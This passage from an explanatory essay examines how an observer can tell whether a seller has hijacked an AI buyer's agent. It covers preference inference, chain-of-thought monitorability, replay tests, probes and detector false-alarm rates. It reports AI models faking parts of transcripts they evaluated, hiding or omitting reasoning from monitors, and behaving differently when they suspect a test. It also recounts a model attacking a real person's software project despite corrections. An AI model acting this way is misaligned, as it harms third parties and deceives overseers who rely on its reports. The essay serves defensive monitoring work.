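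Other changes of objective are impossible to detect this way. In the expected-utility formula, each state s contributes P(s) × U(s, a). We can multiply P(s) by any positive number k(s) and divide U(s, a) by the same number, and the product stays the same. The new probabilities may not add up to one, so we divide them all by their total:

P′(s) = k(s) × P(s) / Σ k(t) × P(t)

U′(s, a) = U(s, a) / k(s)

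Each action's expected utility is then its old value divided by Σ k(t) × P(t). That total is the same for every action, so their ranking doesn't change.

In the laptop example, the state is whether a particular A would fail. To keep the sums short, we count B as costing £680 in either state. The first agent below has learned that A often fails. The second has learned nothing, but it multiplies the value of every pound by two and a half if A would fail and by five sixths if A would work.

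| | A would fail | A would work | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent with new beliefs** | 25% likely | 75% likely | |
| Cost of A | £1,000 | £600 | £700 |
| Cost of B | £680 | £680 | £680 |
| **Agent with a new objective** | 10% likely | 90% likely | |
| Cost of A, as the agent counts it | £2,500 | £500 | £700 |
| Cost of B, as the agent counts it | £1,700 | £567 | £680 |

The two agents make the same choice between any options whose results depend on these states. For example, both will pay up to £25 for a bet that pays £100 when A fails. Showing them new evidence doesn't reveal a difference either, as long as they agree on how likely it is in each state, because Bayes' rule then multiplies both agents' probabilities for a state by the same factor.

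Economists call a utility of the second kind state-dependent. We can rule it out by assuming that a pound is worth the same to the agent whether or not A fails, as it is in the principal's cost formula. A bet then reveals the agent's belief, and a price of £25 means the agent puts A's failure rate at 25%. But the assumption could be false in just the cases that matter. A seller's vivid description of staff staring at dead screens might make the agent dread failures more without changing its estimate of how likely they are.

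### Imperfect reasoners

All of this assumes that the agent reasons perfectly. If it can also make mistakes, there are many more explanations for the same order.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people. They model a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, a buyer's agent that always picks the cheapest laptop could be trying to save money, but it could also be trying to waste money and consistently failing.

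We would normally dismiss the second explanation as far-fetched and choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. One of the simplest explanations is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that it always wants to do exactly what it is doing. Both take hardly more code than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives one of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite goal.

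The result holds only for what they call reasonable programming languages. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength. But the result already assumes that the observer knows how the person would act in every possible situation, which is far more than a real observer knows, so observing more behaviour won't solve the problem.

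People still judge each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An observer of the buyer's agent can make such assumptions openly, for example that pounds count equally in every state, that the agent was pursuing its principal's objective before the seller wrote, and that it reasons about costs the same way afterwards. If the evidence doesn't explain the switch to B under these assumptions, the objective has probably changed.

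The assumption about reasoning is the weakest of these. Zhao and colleagues found that meaningless padding could change a model's answer, so an unexplained order for B may be a mistake by an agent whose objective is intact.

Armstrong and Mindermann find the same ambiguity in advertising. When a manipulative advert leads someone to buy a product, we can describe them as a rational buyer with new wants or as a buyer with the old wants who is now choosing badly. They suggest that an influence overrides a person's goals if it puts them in a situation where they do much worse by those goals than they could have. To apply this test, an observer must first decide what the person's goals are. The test is also too broad, as they acknowledge, because failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their goals. By that standard, a seller would hijack a buyer by failing to correct its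 arithmetic.

### What the agent writes down

Most current agents write out a chain of thought before they act. If the buyer's agent wrote "A now costs £690, so B is cheaper", the observer would have evidence that the agent's beliefs had changed, which the order alone doesn't provide.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor. The paper argues that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful, that is, without reporting what really produced the action. For most practical purposes, it is enough that a monitor can use it to identify something specific, such as whether the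 agent is about to cause harm.

This argument works well for harm, because one careless remark about a plan can be enough to catch an agent that is breaking into a server. It works less well for persuasion, because to classify an order for B, the observer has to know which consideration was decisive, and that requires the agent's account to be faithful.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested faithfulness in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with somebody's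 opinion, only 53.9% of the time, so an observer who reads an agent's chain of thought may not learn that a seller's insistence changed its mind.

The exact numbers depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that some of the methods agreed barely better than chance on sycophancy hints. Young also describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent like that might report a seller's attempt to mislead it but not mention a useful fact that changed what it ordered.

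What an observer can detect depends heavily on which text they read. By a keyword count, Young's models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Something similar happened in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) when one Claude Opus agent decided whether to give resources to another. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned which model the other agent was in 21 of 40 sessions. In 14 sessions, all of which ended with a gift, a judging model found that the agent had said the other's identity influenced it. The agent's visible text mentioned the other's model in only one session, so a principal who read only that text would almost never have known about the influence.

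Some influences may not appear in either text. Smith and colleagues' reviewers, for example, never gave the threats as a reason for approving a request.

### Less to read, and more suspicion

Chains of thought are also becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The paper argues that developers should regularly publish a few standard measurements, so that outsiders can follow the trend.

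The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own measurements on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The laptop calculation takes a person much less time than that, so an agent could compare A and B, or weigh the seller's profit, without writing any of it down.

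Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when researchers told them to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

Many models now suspect that someone is testing them. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. An agent that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in a real negotiation, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

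The transcripts an observer reads can be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making one command appear in place of another. The fakes were all small, and the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning.

### Changing one thing at a time

An observer who can rerun the conversation with one thing changed, as in the earlier tests for wording and filler, doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Four such tests are useful here, and the table gives the result we would expect from each if messages 1, 5 and 6 worked in the most straightforward way. Message 1 is the verifiable test, which we assume was large, message 5 is the false failure rate, and message 6 is the request to aim at the best deal for both sides.

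| Test | Message 1 | Message 5 | Message 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the message | A | A | A |
| Attribute it to an unknown sender | B | A, unless there is a convincing forged proof | B only if the agent takes requests from anyone |
| Restore the 10% failure rate | A | A | B |
| Offer an unrelated choice of monitors | The cheaper one | The cheaper one | The one that earns the seller more |

Removing the message shows whether it made a difference, but not how. Even with 100 runs of each version, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between them. Later messages may also refer to the missing one, so someone has to simulate how the seller would have continued.

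Changing the sender shows whether the agent relied on the content or on who sent it. A test the agent can check should be equally convincing from anyone. If the agent accepts an unproven figure from this seller but not from a stranger, it was trusting the seller's reputation, which may be reasonable if the seller has earned it. For message 6, the most useful comparison is to have the principal send it instead. An agent should aim for the best joint deal if its principal asks, but if it does so just as readily when the seller asks, it isn't distinguishing its principal from its counterpart.

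*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) ran tests of this kind on debating models. It replayed cases in which at least one peer had disagreed with a model, giving the model the peer's full message, only its answer, only its reasoning, or no peer message. The answer alone moved the model towards the peer's view by 0.59 logits, and the reasoning alone moved it by 1.31. If two answers started out equally likely, these shifts would raise the probability of the peer's answer to about 64% and 79%, respectively. The greater influence of reasoning is more encouraging than the padding results, although persuasive reasoning isn't always sound.

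On Llama, the sum of the two effects was 0.69 logits smaller than the effect of the full message, and on Gemma it was 0.43 logits larger. An observer therefore can't always divide an order for B into a part due to the evidence and a part due to the pressure. *Who Convinced Whom?* also found that models gave the same text much more weight when it carried their own name. A seller's claim that ends up in an agent's notes could gain influence in the same way.

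The observer can best test whether the order depends on a belief by restoring the old failure rate. In a copy of the conversation, the observer adds a reliable correction that A fails 10% of the time. An agent that switched because of message 1 or 5 should return to A, but one that switched because of message 6 has no reason to, since its order never depended on A's failure rate. If the agent thought its principal would want a fair deal for the seller, the observer has to correct that belief instead and see whether the agent stops counting the seller's profit.

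This test can turn out badly, as it did in one real case. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project that belonged to a real person outside the exercise. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the mistaken belief that these people weren't real explained the attack. The researchers went back to the moment before the attack, summarised the model's work so far, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the evaluation. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools.

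After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. Its stated belief had changed without changing its behaviour, so an observer who used that belief to explain the behaviour would have been wrong. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

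We don't know the explanation, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. No counterpart had argued Mythos 5 into the attack, so this wasn't hijacking, but a hijacked agent could react to a correction in the same way. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked despite saying that an attack would hurt real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three.

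The written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files too. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A buyer's agent whose goal was to order B could likewise reason its way to a high estimate of A's failure rate, and the transcript would make its choice look like the result of a change of belief.

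The choice of monitors tests whether a new objective has spread. As in the earlier example, one monitor is more expensive and earns the seller more. Evidence about laptops is irrelevant to this choice, so an agent that picks the more expensive monitor has probably started to give weight to the seller's profit. Picking the cheaper one doesn't rule this out, because the agent may have taken the seller's request to apply only to laptops.

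None of the tests reliably separates message 1 from message 5 if the seller has forged its proof well. The agent does the same thing in both cases, and the messages differ in whether A really fails 25% of the time. To find that out, the observer has to investigate the laptops, not the agent.

All these tests are less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it showed too much awareness that the situation was simulated. They also think one newer Claude model may have attacked less partly because it suspected an alignment test. An agent that recognises a replay might order A because that looks loyal, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the seller's message had caused the original order.

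### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that estimates a property of the model's state from its activations. To measure what the buyer's agent believes about A, they could show the model many invented laptops with known failure rates, train a probe to recover those rates, and apply it after the seller's message. A reading near 25% after message 5 and near 10% after message 6 would support our explanations.

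Some evidence suggests that activations can reveal what a chain of thought leaves out. Young cites probing work which found that models' internal states can contain information missing from their written reasoning about whether an answer is correct. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2026 result, "Reasoning Theater", in which probes indicated that models had settled on an answer early and kept producing reasoning anyway. If the agent had settled on B before it reached the test data, its careful analysis of the data wouldn't be the reason for the order.

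Anthropic uses measurements of a model's internals to look for test awareness, which is a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness to a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

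The same procedure could look for signs that a buyer's agent had taken on the seller's interests. cheema's criticism is that Anthropic reports how often test awareness seems to shape a choice, but gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour would change without it. That criticism would apply here too, because a reading that links the seller's profit to an order for B doesn't show that the agent would otherwise have bought A.

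A loyal agent also has to consider what the seller wants to bargain well. A probe would therefore find the seller's profit represented in both loyal and hijacked agents. The agents differ in how they use that information. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but her decision depends on her cards in the first and on Bob's manner in the second.

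A researcher can check how the agent uses the seller's profit by weakening the agent's representation of it and running the decision again. If the agent goes back to A, the profit probably contributed to its order for B. The intervention might also damage something else the agent needs, so the researcher should first confirm that the agent can still compare prices correctly. As Armstrong and Mindermann warn about Alice, looking inside helps only if the parts are labeled correctly. For example, a probe trained to detect "the seller's profit" may have learned to detect any mention of a price.

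### How many alarms are right

A platform can't replay every conversation, so it might use a cheap detector to pick out suspicious messages. Suppose 1% of messages hijack an agent, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are hijackings and the detector catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

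90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

So about 85 in every 100 alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate. Catching every hijacking would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 16.8%, because false alarms would still far outnumber true ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 65%. If only one message in a thousand were a hijacking, less than 2% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

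The detector could still be worth having. If each alarm costs £4 to check, the 585 alarms cost £2,340, or £26 for each hijacking caught, which is less than the £40 the buyer loses on a single unnecessary B. Automatically blocking every flagged message would be much worse, because it would also stop 495 harmless messages, some of which would contain sound evidence like message 1.

The platform could also run the replay tests only on flagged messages. If the tests confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct, and the platform would still catch 81 of the 100 hijackings. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same language model, they may well misclassify the same messages.

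The 90% is the hardest figure to obtain. Measuring it requires a set of messages known to be hijackings, and which messages count as hijackings depends on which of the five views one accepts. Readers in Smith and colleagues' study couldn't even agree reliably on whether an agent had attempted persuasion. A platform would do better to train detectors for narrower categories, such as false claims of authority or requests that an agent serve the other side.

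### What each observer can see

The principal, the platform and the agent have different evidence.

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own wishes, the order, and any messages and reasoning the harness saves | Reports the seller withheld, and activations if another company runs the model |
| Platform | Both sides' messages, including the seller's messages to other buyers | What the buyer wants beyond its instructions, and the agents' private reasoning |
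| Buyer's agent | Its instructions, the seller's messages and its own written reasoning | How the seller treats other buyers, and what it would have done without a message |

The principal can best judge message 3, the argument about repairability, because it knows whether it cares about that. It is badly placed to judge message 2, the true but selected evidence, though a platform might easily catch the selection. If the same seller also sells A, it may be sending its seven good reports on A to other customers, and the platform can put all ten reports together. But the platform could mistake message 6 for hijacking when the buyer and seller belong to the same group and the buyer wants the best joint deal.

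Even a principal with full logs may not have the agent's actual reasoning. The summaries in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, were only the model's own account of its thinking. The company that runs the model can see more, including its activations, but it doesn't know what each buyer wants and may have no right to read their negotiations.

The agent sees everything as it happens and can stop before it orders, but the conversation may already have changed its judgment. Asking it "Has the seller influenced you improperly?" is therefore of limited use. A fresh copy of the agent that reads only the principal's instructions and the proposed order is a better judge. The copy shouldn't read the seller's arguments, since they might persuade it too.

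The harness can help by recording the agent's estimates before and after every message. Suppose A's estimated failure rate rises from 10% to 22.5% when the test arrives. The principal knows which claim to check and can repeat the calculation itself. If the agent switches from A to B without changing any estimate, the principal should ask why before it pays.
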